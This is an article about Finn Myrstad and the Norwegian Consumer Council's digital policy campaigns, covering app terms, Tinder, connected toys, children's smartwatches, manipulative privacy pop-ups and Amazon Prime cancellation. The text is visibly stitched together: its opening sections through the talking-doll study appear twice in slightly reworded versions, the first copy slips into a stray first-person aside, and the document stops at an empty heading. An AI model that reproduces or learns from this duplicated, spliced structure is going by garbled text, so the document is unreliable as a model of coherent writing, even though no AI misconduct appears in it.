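# Finn Myrstad and the Norwegian Consumer Council's digital policy work

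## The post, the institution and the first campaigns, to 2018

Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad is director of digital policy at the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), a consumer advocate that the Norwegian state funds but does not direct on consumer policy. He leads its work on privacy, security, manipulative design and other digital issues, and presents much of it in public. This work is relevant to AI governance because the Council first tried its approach on phone apps and talking dolls, then applied it to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request). The Council examines how a product affects its users, checks this against existing consumer and data protection law, and asks the authorities to act.

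Before he joined the Council, Myrstad worked in politics, energy and the private sector, according to his OECD speaker profile, *Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad*. He has a master's degree in EU politics from the London School of Economics and, according to the Privacy Conference 2018's *Finn Myrstad*, an executive MBA from Hult International Business School. In 2015 he headed the Council's digital services section, and from 2016 the Council also gave his title as director of digital policy. TACD's *Finn Myrstad* lists TED, the European Parliament and the G20 among his audiences.

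### The Council and the two authorities

The Norwegian Consumer Council, which dates from 1953, is a public body under the Ministry of Children and Families. The ministry appoints its board and sets its statutes, but the minister is not constitutionally responsible for the Council's opinions. The Council's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, lists a state grant of just under 129 million kroner for that year and 109 employees. Its statutes require the Council to press for consumer influence in society. It advises individuals, publishes tests, answers government consultations, sits on complaint boards and takes cases of principle to court. It cannot fine companies or order them to stop a practice, so it complains to bodies that can.

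The Consumer Authority (Forbrukertilsynet) enforces marketing law and acts against unfair contract terms. It was called the Consumer Ombudsman until 2018, and its annual report for 2016 described it as mainly the preventive part of the state's consumer apparatus, stepping in before people are misled or end up in disputes. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, enforces privacy law and can impose fines, as it did after the Council's 2020 complaint about the dating app Grindr. The Council also mediated in individual disputes until 2021, when that work and the last regional offices moved to the Consumer Authority, leaving the Council purely an advocate.

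Most of the Council's digital complaints rest on EU law, although Norway is not an EU member. This is because the European Economic Area agreement extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein and obliges them to adopt the rules that go with it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became part of Norwegian law through this agreement, as the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation (2018) explained to parliament. Before the GDPR, the Norwegian acts on personal data and marketing were based on EU directives. If an app's terms break one of these acts, there is therefore a good argument that they also break the law in Germany or France, though each country's authority decides that for itself.

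### TACD and the hearing of June 2015

Myrstad also works through the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a forum in which about 75 consumer organisations from the EU and the United States address governments on both sides. He is the European chair of its digital committee, formerly the Information Society Committee. The committee covers subjects including privacy, competition, international trade and artificial intelligence, according to *Finn Myrstad*, a profile from CPDP, a Brussels privacy conference.

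On 16 June 2015, Myrstad spoke at a European Parliament hearing on trade and data privacy. The EU was then negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) with the United States and a wider agreement on services, and both touched on cross-border data transfers. The committees on international trade and on civil liberties held the hearing jointly to examine how far the talks respected the EU's existing data privacy law, according to the European Parliament's *Newsletter 56* (2015). TACD's *Trade agreements and data flows* records that Myrstad and Anna Fielder, the chair of Privacy International, both argued there for keeping transfers of personal information out of TTIP.

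In his slides for the hearing, *Trade agreements and data flows*, Myrstad (2015) made three points. The first was that consumers on both sides of the Atlantic wanted better privacy. For the US, he cited a Pew Research Center survey from November 2014 in which 91% agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use personal information. The second was that Safe Harbour had failed Europeans. This scheme, which dated from 2000, allowed US companies to receive personal data from Europe if they declared that they followed a set of privacy principles. Myrstad cited a 2014 complaint by the Center for Digital Democracy, a US group, against 30 companies, mostly for disclosing too little about what they collected and for offering no usable way to opt out. The third was that trade agreements should not be used to regulate data protection. He asked the EU not to negotiate data rules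 in TTIP until it had finished its own reform, and to secure either a general clause applying EU data protection to everything offered to EU consumers or an explicit exception modelled on Article XIV of the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

Business representatives disagreed. Ordinary trade involves moving data, as when a cash machine abroad reads a customer's account details or a truck reports to headquarters for maintenance (EU Reporter, *Trade agreements*, 2015). Some at the hearing feared that restrictive rules would burden European firms and make them less competitive. According to *EU Parliament Hearing* (Ermert, 2015), Chris Sherwood of the Allegro Group made this argument on behalf of an industry coalition, and Paul Nemitz of the European Commission replied that one might as well call quality products a burden.

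Hardly anyone at the hearing wanted to stop data flows. Participants disagreed more about who should judge a privacy rule once a trade partner calls it a barrier. Nemitz thought the existing GATS exception was enough, but it protects privacy laws only if they meet certain conditions, such as not discriminating arbitrarily, and a trade tribunal can review whether they do. The civil liberties committee had already asked for an exemption without such conditions, as the LSE (2015) reported that spring. In his slides, Myrstad was open to either solution.

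Safe Harbour ended less than four months later, on 6 October 2015, when the EU's Court of Justice declared invalid the Commission decision behind it. The case came from a complaint about Facebook by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, and the court based its ruling on US authorities' access to Europeans' data and the lack of legal remedies. The judgment supported Myrstad's conclusion, but on grounds other than the consumer complaints he had cited. TTIP was never signed.

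### How a campaign works

By 2014 the Council was already using the method that its later, more elaborate campaigns followed. That year it read the terms of cloud storage services and found that Apple claimed the right to change its iCloud agreement at any time without notice. It complained to the Consumer Ombudsman, and within a few months Apple changed the terms worldwide.

The Council picks products that are popular in Norway and usually sold elsewhere too. Its staff check the terms of use and privacy policies against a list of criteria, and for the toys and watches they marked each criterion green, yellow or red. An outside firm or institute then tests where the product sends data and how easily a stranger can get in. The Council publishes the results in English and files complaints in Norway. Sister organisations, which receive the analysis in advance, write to their own authorities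 the same day, often through BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups in Brussels. The criteria come partly from legislation and partly from the Council's view of what consumers should be able to expect, so a red mark is an advocate's opinion rather than a finding that the product breaks the law.

Myrstad directs these campaigns and speaks for them, but that does not make him the author of the reports. The credits of the 2016 app study list him as "project owner", followed by six colleagues: advisers, a lawyer, a communications adviser and a designer. The technical tests have their own authors, from outside the Council.

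### App terms and Tinder

For its 2016 study *APPFAIL*, the Norwegian Consumer Council read the terms of 20 free apps between June and December 2015. Five were for fitness and diet, eight were social or dating apps, and seven were Norwegian services such as the payment app Vipps.

| What the Council found in the terms | Apps |
|---|---|
| Pledge notice before the terms change | 4 of 20 |
| Do not explain the permissions they ask for | 7 of 20 |
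| Ask for permissions the Council thought excessive | 11 of 20 |
| Reserve a right to sublicense users' content to unspecified parties | 13 of 16 relevant apps |
| Name the third parties that receive personal data | 0 of 20 |
| Make no pledge to delete personal data after a period of inactivity | 16 of 20 |
| Can close an account without valid cause or notice | 9 of 20 |

The Council picked the twenty apps by hand, so they do not represent the millions available, and it only hypothesized that others had the same faults. Terms also show what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it actually does. The technical test helps with this second problem. *Privacy in Mobile Apps* (Pultier, Harrand and Brandtzæg, 2016), a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, measured the data that the apps sent out. Comparing the measurements with the terms showed that the dating app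 Happn sent personal data to a third party, that Runkeeper tracked location while the app was not in use, and that Vipps shared data with Facebook. The companies had not disclosed any of this in their terms. The Council, as SINTEF's client, commented on a draft of the report, and SINTEF corrected the section on the game Wordfeud a month after the final version.

In May 2016 the Council separately drew attention to the length of app terms. It gathered the terms for 33 apps, the number on an average Norwegian's phone, and counted more than 250,000 words, longer than the New Testament. It then invited guests to read them aloud. Myrstad called the state of such terms "bordering on the absurd" in the Norwegian Consumer Council's *250,000 words of app terms and conditions* (2016). The stunt rested on a legal argument that it is hard to claim anyone has given informed consent to terms nobody can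 read.

The Tinder complaint had gone to the Consumer Ombudsman on 3 March. Tinder claimed an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence to whatever users posted on its dating app, with the right to adapt it and pass it on. It could also change its terms without notice and delete accounts without giving a reason. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2016) argued that this broke the Norwegian marketing act and the EU directives on unfair terms and data protection. Myrstad anticipated the defence that Tinder was an American company, and argued that Norwegian law applied because Tinder addressed Norwegians by offering the service in Norwegian. Some consumer groups elsewhere in Europe were to write to their own authorities that day, and BEUC's *Dating app Tinder owns and exploits users’ content* (2016) publicised the findings.

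That summer the Norwegian Consumer Ombudsman, Gry Nergård, acknowledged some changes by Tinder but found the terms still too long and unclear. Her demands included a Norwegian translation, Norwegian law in place of American, and a way for users to settle disputes without travelling to Texas. Tinder agreed in March 2017. It shortened the terms, promised to tell users about important changes and to delete their content when they closed an account, and gave up using their photos for marketing without consent. The Ombudsman closed the case and noted that the changes would also apply to users in the rest of the world.

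In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Tinder bends for consumer pressure* (2017), Myrstad said that Tinder had met all the key points of the complaint. He also welcomed a change to the app, which had previously imported all of a user's Facebook photos by default. Default settings became the subject of a Council report in 2018. In a statement carried by the International Business Times, Tinder described a "collaborative partnership" with the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had concluded that the old terms broke the law in several places, but because Tinder gave way, no court tested that view, and Tinder paid no fine.

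### Talking dolls

On 6 December 2016, the Council published a study of three toys that listen to children and answer them: the doll My Friend Cayla and the robot i-Que, both made by Genesis Toys of Los Angeles, and Mattel's Hello Barbie, which was sold only in North America. Council staff read the terms of use, and the consultancy Bouvet tested the toys.

Cayla and i-Que connect by Bluetooth to a phone or tablet, where an app handles their other functions over the internet. Bluetooth devices normally require a code or a button press before they accept a new phone, so that only someone holding the device can connect. Bouvet found neither safeguard in these toys. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016) explains that anyone within about 15 metres could connect to a toy and play any sound through it, if it was on and not already paired. The testers also connected one phone to the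 toy, called that phone from another, and could then talk and listen through the doll, with a light on Cayla's necklace as the only sign.

British security testers had demonstrated the flaw in early 2015. The UK distributor dismissed the demonstration as an isolated example by specialists, and a Genesis representative said the company had fixed the vulnerabilities. Bouvet's test in late 2016 showed that it had not, and the new "Party Time" version of Cayla had the same open connection. This seems to me the most damaging part of the study, because it concerns what the companies knew.

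## The post, the institution and the first campaigns, to 2018

Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad is director of digital policy at the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), a consumer advocate that is funded by the Norwegian state but independent of it on consumer policy. He leads the Council's work on privacy, security, manipulative design and other digital subjects, and presents much of it in public. In this work, the Council examines what a product does to its users, checks whether that complies with existing consumer and data protection law, and asks the authorities to act. It first tried this approach on phone apps and talking dolls, and later applied it to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request), which makes the work relevant to AI governance.

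Myrstad worked in politics, energy and the private sector before joining the Council, according to the OECD's speaker profile, *Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad*. He has a master's degree in EU politics from the London School of Economics and, according to the Privacy Conference 2018's *Finn Myrstad*, an executive MBA from Hult International Business School. In 2015 he headed the Council's digital services section. From 2016 the Council also called him its director of digital policy. TACD's *Finn Myrstad* lists the TED conference, the European Parliament and the G20 among his audiences.

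### The Council and the two authorities

The Norwegian Consumer Council, founded in 1953, is a public body under the Ministry of Children and Families. The ministry appoints its board and sets its statutes, but the minister is not constitutionally responsible for the Council's opinions. The Council's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, lists a state grant of just under 129 million kroner for that year and 109 employees. The statutes require the Council to press for consumer influence in society. It advises individuals, publishes tests, answers government consultations, sits on complaint boards and takes cases of principle to court. It cannot fine companies or order them to stop a practice, so it files complaints with bodies that have those powers.

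The Consumer Authority (Forbrukertilsynet) enforces marketing law and acts against unfair contract terms. Until 2018 it was called the Consumer Ombudsman, and its 2016 annual report described it as mainly the preventive part of the state's consumer apparatus, there to step in before traders mislead people or disputes arise. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, enforces privacy law and can issue fines, as it did after the Council's 2020 complaint about the dating app Grindr. The division between the Council and the Consumer Authority was less clear until 2021, because the Council also mediated individual disputes. That year, this work and the last regional offices moved to the Consumer Authority, leaving the Council purely an advocate.

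The Council's digital complaints rely heavily on EU law, although Norway is not an EU member, because the European Economic Area agreement extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein and obliges them to adopt its rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became Norwegian law through this agreement, as the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation (2018) explained to parliament. Even before the GDPR, the Norwegian acts on personal data and marketing were based on EU directives. If an app's terms break one of these acts, there is therefore a good argument that they also break the law in Germany or France, though each country's authority decides that for itself.

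### TACD and the hearing of June 2015

Myrstad also chairs the digital committee, formerly the Information Society Committee, of the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD) for the European side. TACD is a forum of about 75 consumer organisations from the EU and the United States that addresses governments on both sides. CPDP's conference profile *Finn Myrstad* lists privacy, competition, international trade and artificial intelligence among the committee's subjects.

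On 16 June 2015, Myrstad spoke at a joint hearing of the European Parliament's committees on international trade and civil liberties. The EU was then negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) with the United States and a wider agreement on services, and both touched on the movement of data across borders. The committees asked how far the talks respected the EU's existing privacy law, according to the Parliament's *Newsletter 56* (2015). Myrstad and Anna Fielder, the chair of Privacy International, both argued at the hearing for keeping transfers of personal information out of TTIP, according to TACD's *Trade agreements and data flows*.

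One of the three messages in Myrstad's slides for the hearing, *Trade agreements and data flows* (2015), was that consumers on both sides of the Atlantic wanted better privacy. As evidence for American consumers, he cited a Pew survey from November 2014 in which 91% of respondents agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use personal information.

The second message was that Safe Harbour had failed Europeans. The scheme, which dated from 2000, let US companies receive personal data from Europe if they declared that they followed a set of privacy principles. Myrstad cited a complaint that the Center for Digital Democracy, a US group, had filed against 30 data companies in 2014. It accused them of, among other things, disclosing too little about what they collected and offering no easy way to opt out. Giovanni Buttarelli, the EU's data protection supervisor, reminded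 the same hearing of Parliament's own warning about the scheme's weaknesses, in a passage in Statewatch's *EU*.

Thirdly, Myrstad argued that trade agreements were the wrong place to regulate data protection. He asked the EU not to negotiate data rules in TTIP until it had finished reforming its own. He also wanted either a general clause applying EU data protection to everything offered to EU consumers, or an explicit exception based on Article XIV of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

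Some business representatives at the hearing, however, feared that restrictive rules would burden European firms and make them less competitive. Even ordinary trade involves moving data. EU Reporter's *Trade agreements* (2015) gave the examples of a cash machine abroad that reads a customer's account details and a truck that reports to headquarters for maintenance. According to Ermert (2015), in *EU Parliament Hearing*, Chris Sherwood of the Allegro Group, speaking for an industry coalition, called data protection a burden, and Paul Nemitz of the European Commission answered that one might as well call quality products a burden.

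Hardly anyone wanted to stop data from flowing, but people disagreed more over who should judge a privacy rule once a trade partner calls it a barrier. Nemitz thought the existing GATS exception was enough. But that exception protects privacy laws only if they meet certain conditions, such as not discriminating arbitrarily, and a trade tribunal can examine whether they do. The civil liberties committee had already asked for an exemption without such conditions, as the LSE (2015) reported that spring. Either solution would have fit the position in Myrstad's slides.

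Safe Harbour ended less than four months later, on 6 October 2015, when the EU's Court of Justice invalidated the Commission decision behind it. The case arose from a complaint about Facebook by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court based its ruling on US authorities' access to Europeans' data and the lack of legal remedies. The judgment supported Myrstad's conclusion, but on different grounds from the consumer complaint he had cited. TTIP was never signed.

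### How a campaign works

By 2014 the Council was using a simpler version of the method it followed in later campaigns. That year it read the terms of cloud storage services and found that Apple claimed the right to change its iCloud agreement at any time without notice. The Council complained to the Consumer Ombudsman, and Apple changed the terms worldwide within a few months, according to the Council's *APPFAIL* (2016).

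The Council picks products that are popular in Norway and usually sold elsewhere too. Its staff check the terms of use and privacy policies against a list of criteria, and for the toys and watches they marked each point green, yellow or red. An outside firm or institute then tests where the product sends data and how easily a stranger can get into it. The Council publishes the results in English and files complaints in Norway. Sister organisations write to their own authorities, where possible on the same day and often through BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups in Brussels. A red mark is an advocate's opinion, not a finding of illegality, because the criteria come partly from legislation and partly from the Council's own view of what consumers should be able to expect.

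Myrstad directs these campaigns and speaks for them, but he is not necessarily the author of their reports. The credits of the 2016 app study list him as "project owner", followed by six colleagues: advisers, a legal adviser, a communications adviser and a designer. The technical tests have separate authors from outside the Council.

### App terms and Tinder

For the app study, Norwegian Consumer Council staff read the terms of 20 free apps between June and December 2015. Five were for fitness and diet, eight were social or dating apps, and seven were Norwegian services such as the payment app Vipps.

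| What the Council found in the terms | Apps |
|---|---|
| Pledge notice before the terms change | 4 of 20 |
| Do not explain the permissions they ask for | 7 of 20 |
| Ask for permissions the Council thought excessive | 11 of 20 |
| Reserve a right to sublicense users' content to unspecified parties | 13 of 16 relevant apps |
| Name the third parties that receive personal data | 0 of 20 |
| Make no pledge to delete personal data after a period of inactivity | 16 of 20 |
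| Can close an account without valid cause or notice | 9 of 20 |

Twenty hand-picked apps cannot represent the millions available, and the Council only hypothesised that many others had the same faults. Terms also show what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it does. The technical test helps with this second problem. *Privacy in Mobile Apps* (Pultier, Harrand and Brandtzæg, 2016), a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, presents measurements of the data leaving the apps, which the Council compared with the terms. The dating app Happn sent personal data to a third party, Runkeeper tracked location while the app was not in use, and Vipps shared data with Facebook. The companies had not disclosed any of this in their terms. The Council, as client, commented on a draft of the SINTEF report, and SINTEF corrected the section on the game Wordfeud about a month after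 the final version.

In May 2016 the Council gathered the terms for 33 apps, the number on an average Norwegian's phone, to show how long they were. They came to more than 250,000 words, longer than the New Testament, and the Council then invited guests to read them aloud. Myrstad called the state of such terms "bordering on the absurd" in the Norwegian Consumer Council's *250,000 words of app terms and conditions* (2016). The legal argument behind the stunt was that it is hard to maintain that anyone has given informed consent to terms nobody can read.

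The Tinder complaint had gone to the Consumer Ombudsman on 3 March. The dating app claimed an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence to whatever its users posted, with the right to adapt it and pass it on. It could also change its terms without notice and delete accounts without giving a reason. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2016) argued that these terms broke the Norwegian marketing act and the EU directives on unfair terms and data protection. Myrstad said Norwegian law applied even though Tinder was an American company, because it offered the service in Norwegian and was therefore addressing Norwegians. Some consumer groups in other European countries planned to write to their own authorities that day, and BEUC publicised the findings in *Dating app Tinder owns and exploits users’ content* (2016).

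That summer the Norwegian Consumer Ombudsman, Gry Nergård, acknowledged that Tinder had made some changes but still found the terms too long and unclear. Her demands included a Norwegian translation, Norwegian law in place of American, and a way for users to settle disputes without travelling to Texas. Tinder agreed in March 2017. It shortened the terms, promised to tell users about important changes and to delete their content when they closed an account, and gave up any right to use their photos for marketing without consent. The Ombudsman closed the case and noted that the changes would apply to users worldwide.

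In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Tinder bends for consumer pressure* (2017), Myrstad said Tinder had met all the key points of the complaint. He also welcomed a change to the app, which had collected all of a user's Facebook photos by default. (The Council published a report on default privacy settings in 2018.) In a statement carried by the International Business Times, Tinder described a "collaborative partnership" with the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had concluded that the old terms broke the law in several places, but Tinder negotiated changes and the matter ended without a judgment.

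### Talking dolls

On 6 December 2016, the Council published its study of three toys that listen to a child and answer. The doll My Friend Cayla and the robot i-Que came from Genesis Toys of Los Angeles. The third toy was Mattel's Hello Barbie, then sold only in North America. Council staff read the terms, and the consultancy Bouvet tested the toys.

Cayla and i-Que connect by Bluetooth to a phone or tablet running an app that uses the internet. Many Bluetooth devices require a code or the press of a button before they accept a new phone, which helps keep strangers from connecting. Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016) found neither safeguard in these toys. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), anyone within about 15 metres could connect to a toy that was on and not already paired, and play any sound through it. The testers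 also connected a phone to the doll, called that phone from another, and could then talk and listen through the doll, with a light on Cayla's necklace as the only sign.

Security testers had already demonstrated the flaw in early 2015. The UK distributor then dismissed the demonstration as an isolated example by specialists, and a representative of Genesis said the vulnerabilities had been fixed. Bouvet's test in late 2016 showed that they had not, and the new "Party Time" version of Cayla had the same open connection. This is the part of the study most damaging to the companies, because they already knew about the fault.

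The evidence on recordings is a little weaker. Bouvet saw the two apps send encrypted files to an address in Burlington, Massachusetts, where the speech recognition company Nuance has its main offices, and assumed from the files' size that they contained the user's voice. That is very likely right, since Nuance supplied the speech recognition and Genesis acknowledged such transfers in its terms. But *Connected toys violate European consumer law* (2016), the Norwegian Consumer Council's press release, stated as fact that anything the child told the doll went to Nuance. The testers also found that Genesis seemed to receive no user data, although it had reserved wide rights to it. Hello Barbie did better on security because it used an encrypted connection to its own speech supplier.

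The Norwegian Consumer Council sent its *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys* (2016), which covered Cayla and i-Que, to Datatilsynet and the Ombudsman the same day. Consumer groups elsewhere in Europe complained to their authorities, and American groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The Council also pointed out that the EU's toy safety directive covered dangers such as fire, chemicals and electric shock but had no rule on digital security.

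The first concrete result came in Germany, where the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced on 17 February 2017 that it had banned Cayla. It relied on a section of the German telecommunications act that forbids transmitters disguised as everyday objects and suited to secret listening. BEUC's *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* linked the ban to the Norwegian study. The German announcement does not mention the study, and the ban rested on a legal ground the Council had not argued, so how much the campaign contributed is uncertain. Genesis said on its website that it was committed to protecting families' personal information, the Gulf Times reported.

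### Children's watches

Ten months after its campaign on toys, the Council examined watches that let parents call a child and follow the child's location on a map. It bought the Gator 2, Tinitell, Viksfjord and Xplora in Norwegian shops and had the security company Mnemonic test them. The results, published in the Council's *#WatchOut* (2017), were worse than those for the dolls. Mnemonic found critical flaws in three of the four watches. In two of them, an attacker could take over the app, see where the child was and had been, and contact the child without the parents' knowledge. Gator sent children's locations to China unencrypted. A user of the Viksfjord's app could listen in by sending a text message that made the watch place a silent call.

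Even the safety features were unreliable. Gator's SOS button sometimes worked only once before needing a restart, and sometimes did not work at all. The problem extended beyond one small Norwegian brand, because the Viksfjord was a relabelled Chinese watch. Its app, SeTracker, had more than 4.2 million downloads and served many near-identical watches under other names.

Tinitell, the children's smartwatch with the fewest features, came out best, and the Norwegian Consumer Council (2017) left it out of its formal complaint. On 18 October 2017, the day the Council went public, BEUC sent the European Commission a letter, *Serious security and data protection flaws in smartwatches for children* (2017). Seven American groups wrote to the FTC, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Smartwatches for Parents to Safeguard Their Children Could Put Them at Risk* (2017).

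Datatilsynet had warned the manufacturers and importers before publication, and the manufacturers claimed to have fixed some of the flaws. The Council had the Gator and Viksfjord watches retested and reported in December, in *Critical security flaws remain in smartwatches for kids* (2017), that the problems were still there and that new ones had appeared. Gator's Norwegian seller had given customers a newer model as compensation, and that watch stored voice messages between parents and children on an open web server. "These companies' promises cannot be trusted," Myrstad said. The seller wrote to its customers about the new flaws and promised a security patch.

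Germany banned the sale and possession of such watches under the section it had used against Cayla, as CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?* explains. In April 2018 FTC staff warned Gator's Chinese manufacturer and Tinitell that they might be breaking US rules on children's online privacy, according to a notice that Dissent (2018) posted. Tinitell, the best of the four in Norway, had by then stopped selling its watches.

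In Norway the Ombudsman pursued the sellers over their advertising and contracts, and called the Council's complaint "an important factor" in the case. By July 2018 Gator and Xplora had stopped playing on parents' fears in their advertisements and had opened the watches to other phone companies' SIM cards, and one of them had cut its terms from 16 pages to about five. The regulator, by then called the Consumer Authority, announced that it had closed both cases in *Great changes in smartwatches for children* (2018). The settlement covered the companies' marketing and contracts, while Datatilsynet was responsible for the question of whether a stranger could still get into the watches.

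## Manipulative design, from privacy settings to Amazon Prime, 2018 to 2025

In 2018 the Council shifted its focus from companies' terms to the design of the screens where people accept them. Harry Brignull, a user experience researcher, had coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interface designs that benefit a business by tricking users into doing things they might not want to do. The Council adopted the term and later also wrote of "manipulative" or "deceptive" design.

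The idea of dark patterns builds on behavioural psychology. A nudge steers people by how it presents a choice, as when a restaurant lists its healthier dishes more prominently on the menu. Nudges work because people have predictable biases: they tend to leave default settings alone, choose the easiest option and dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. A dark pattern uses these biases against the user's interests. The Council accepted that none of the techniques is unethical in itself, so its objection depends on whose interests the design serves. Privacy choices are especially open to abuse because the user gets the service at once, while the downsides of giving up data come later and are hard to estimate.

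### The privacy pop-ups of 2018

The GDPR took effect in the EU on 25 May 2018, and that spring large technology companies asked their European users to review their privacy settings. Testers for the Norwegian Consumer Council's report *Deceived by Design* (2018) clicked through pop-ups from Facebook and Google and the privacy screens in a Windows 10 update. They used dummy accounts, checked the results against their own accounts and drew flowcharts of the routes a user could take.

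| | Facebook | Google | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the quickest route | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Extra clicks to manage data settings | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Options the company had switched on in advance | Ads based on partners' data, face recognition | Personalised ads | None |
| What users heard about refusing | Declining the new terms meant deleting the account | They could no longer mute some ads | The device would work normally with basic data sharing |

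(The main text of the report gives Facebook's quick route as four clicks, but the long route comes to 13 in both counts.)

Defaults matter most because most people never change them. Google turned personalised advertising on by default but left location history and voice recordings off. Facebook's default for face recognition was harder to notice. The headline read "Turn on face recognition if you want us to use this technology", but anyone who clicked "Accept and continue" turned it on.

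Facebook also made it easier to accept the defaults than to change them. The accept button was bright blue, while the button for managing data settings was grey and led to a longer series of screens. Microsoft required the same number of clicks for either option, which is good evidence that Facebook's extra steps were a choice, not a technical necessity. But Microsoft also depends less on advertising, so it had less to lose.

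Framing means describing the options so that one of them looks foolish or risky. Facebook warned users that with face recognition off, it could not use the technology to detect a stranger impersonating them with a stolen photo, but it did not explain what else it might do with the data. Google told people who switched off personalised advertising that they would still see ads, but less useful ones. Even Microsoft illustrated "yes" with a shining lightbulb and "no" with a dim one.

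All three companies also timed the questions for when people were trying to use the service or start their computer, and none clearly offered the option to decide later. Facebook claimed that users had to finish the review before they could continue, but on a phone they could close the pop-up and carry on.

The weakest evidence in the report concerns Google's promise that users could "easily delete specific items or entire topics". Two testers followed between 30 and 40 links without finding out how to delete their whole location history, then found the answer through a Google search. Three of five other testers managed it within the dashboard. The Council concluded that most users would probably give up, but seven testers is a small sample for that conclusion.

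The Council questioned whether consent obtained this way was "freely given" and "informed", and whether the settings protected data by default, as the GDPR requires. It did not attempt a full legal analysis. It said it had not shown the companies its findings before publication because the findings only illustrated a general problem. Facebook replied in the press that it had spent 18 months preparing for the GDPR and had made its privacy settings easier to find. Google pointed to years of work on its controls and to extensive testing with users.

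On the day of publication, consumer groups in several European countries wrote to their privacy regulators, and American groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the FTC to investigate (Fortune, 2018). Later that year the Council and seven other European organisations launched a campaign against the way Google got people to switch on location tracking. The Irish data protection authority was still investigating the campaign's complaint in January 2021.

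### Cancelling Amazon Prime

By then the Council had applied the same analysis to paid subscriptions. Amazon Prime, a paid membership that combines free delivery, video streaming and other benefits, had more than 150 million subscribers worldwide. For the Council's *You can log out, but you can never leave* (2021), testers cancelled Prime memberships in October and November 2020. They took screenshots on an iPhone and repeated the process on other phones, on computers and on Amazon's European sites, finding only minor differences.

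Joining took two clicks on an advertisement for a free trial. Leaving took at least seven:

1. The user opens the menu, chooses "Account" and scrolls down to "Prime membership".
2. A page promotes the benefits of Prime. The way out is a smaller text link, "Manage membership".
3. The next page has an "End membership" button, beside a warning about losing access to Prime benefits.
4. Clicking it opens a page with a yellow warning triangle and a long list of benefits "you will lose". A click on any of these leads out of the process, and the user has to start again. Further down are "Keep My Benefits", "Cancel My Benefits" and "Remind Me Later".
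5. "Cancel My Benefits" leads to another page of warnings and an offer, in one test a saving of $36.88 a year for switching to annual payment. The button for going on is now "Continue to Cancel".
6. The last page opens with Amazon's regret at seeing the customer go, and offers to pause the membership, keep it or send a reminder. Only below these buttons, and yet another warning, can the user end the membership, either at once with a refund or at the end of the billing period.

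Amazon then sent an email headed "Oh no! Your Prime benefits are ending!", with a button that restored the membership in a single click.

The Council classed the long route to cancel as obstruction and the changing button names as misdirection, since "Keep My Benefits" meant stopping the cancellation. Repeated prompts also wear people down. Amazon kept asking users whether they were sure after they had already decided, and the Council counted five prominent ways to leave the cancellation process. Wording that makes people feel bad about a choice is called "confirmshaming". "They play on your fears," Myrstad said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Consumer groups target Amazon Prime’s cancellation process*.

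In a footnote, the Council reported that a brief check suggested customers who subscribed only to Prime Video could cancel far more easily, so Amazon knew how to build a simpler process. The screenshots do not show how many people gave up before finishing. In a Council survey of 1,000 Norwegians that autumn, about a quarter said they had had trouble cancelling a digital subscription, but the question covered digital services in general.

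Amazon rejected the criticism. In *Amazon makes it too difficult to cancel Prime, groups tell FTC* (Day and Brody, 2021), a spokesperson said that members could cancel easily online, by phone or by switching off automatic renewal, and that the pages gave "a full view of the benefits and services members are canceling". This defence has some merit, because a customer may well want to know that a cancellation affects other purchases. But it does not explain why the same information had to appear on page after page, or why the wording on the cancellation button kept changing.

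### The complaints of January 2021

The Council complained to the Consumer Authority on 14 January 2021, the day it published the report. It relied on the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which Norway applies through its Marketing Control Act. Under the directive, a practice is misleading if it leaves out information that consumers need for a decision. When authorities judge whether a practice is aggressive, they must consider any "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract. The Norwegian act treats misleading and aggressive practices as unfair in every case, according to the law firm Thommessen. Myrstad said in the Council's *Amazon manipulates customers to stay subscribed* (2021) that ending a subscription should be as easy as starting one.

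Sixteen other organisations in Europe and the United States acted on the report. In Washington, a coalition led by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the FTC the same day. According to Day and Brody, the coalition drew on the Norwegian complaint and argued that the steps might violate FTC rules and other consumer protection laws.

Myrstad himself signed a second letter to the FTC, on 19 January, as European co-chair of the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue's (TACD) digital committee. In *You Can Log Out, But You can Never Leave* (TACD, 2021), he and the American co-chair, Burcu Kilic of Public Citizen, supported their members' complaints and asked EU and US authorities to set a precedent by deciding against Amazon. They noted that millions of people had come to rely on online shopping during the pandemic, and cited a 2019 TACD study that criticised Amazon's tracking. The letter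 mainly showed the FTC that the complaint had support on both sides of the Atlantic. It contained no new evidence about cancellation, and both signatories worked for organisations that had already complained.

### Myrstad at the FTC workshop and in Brussels

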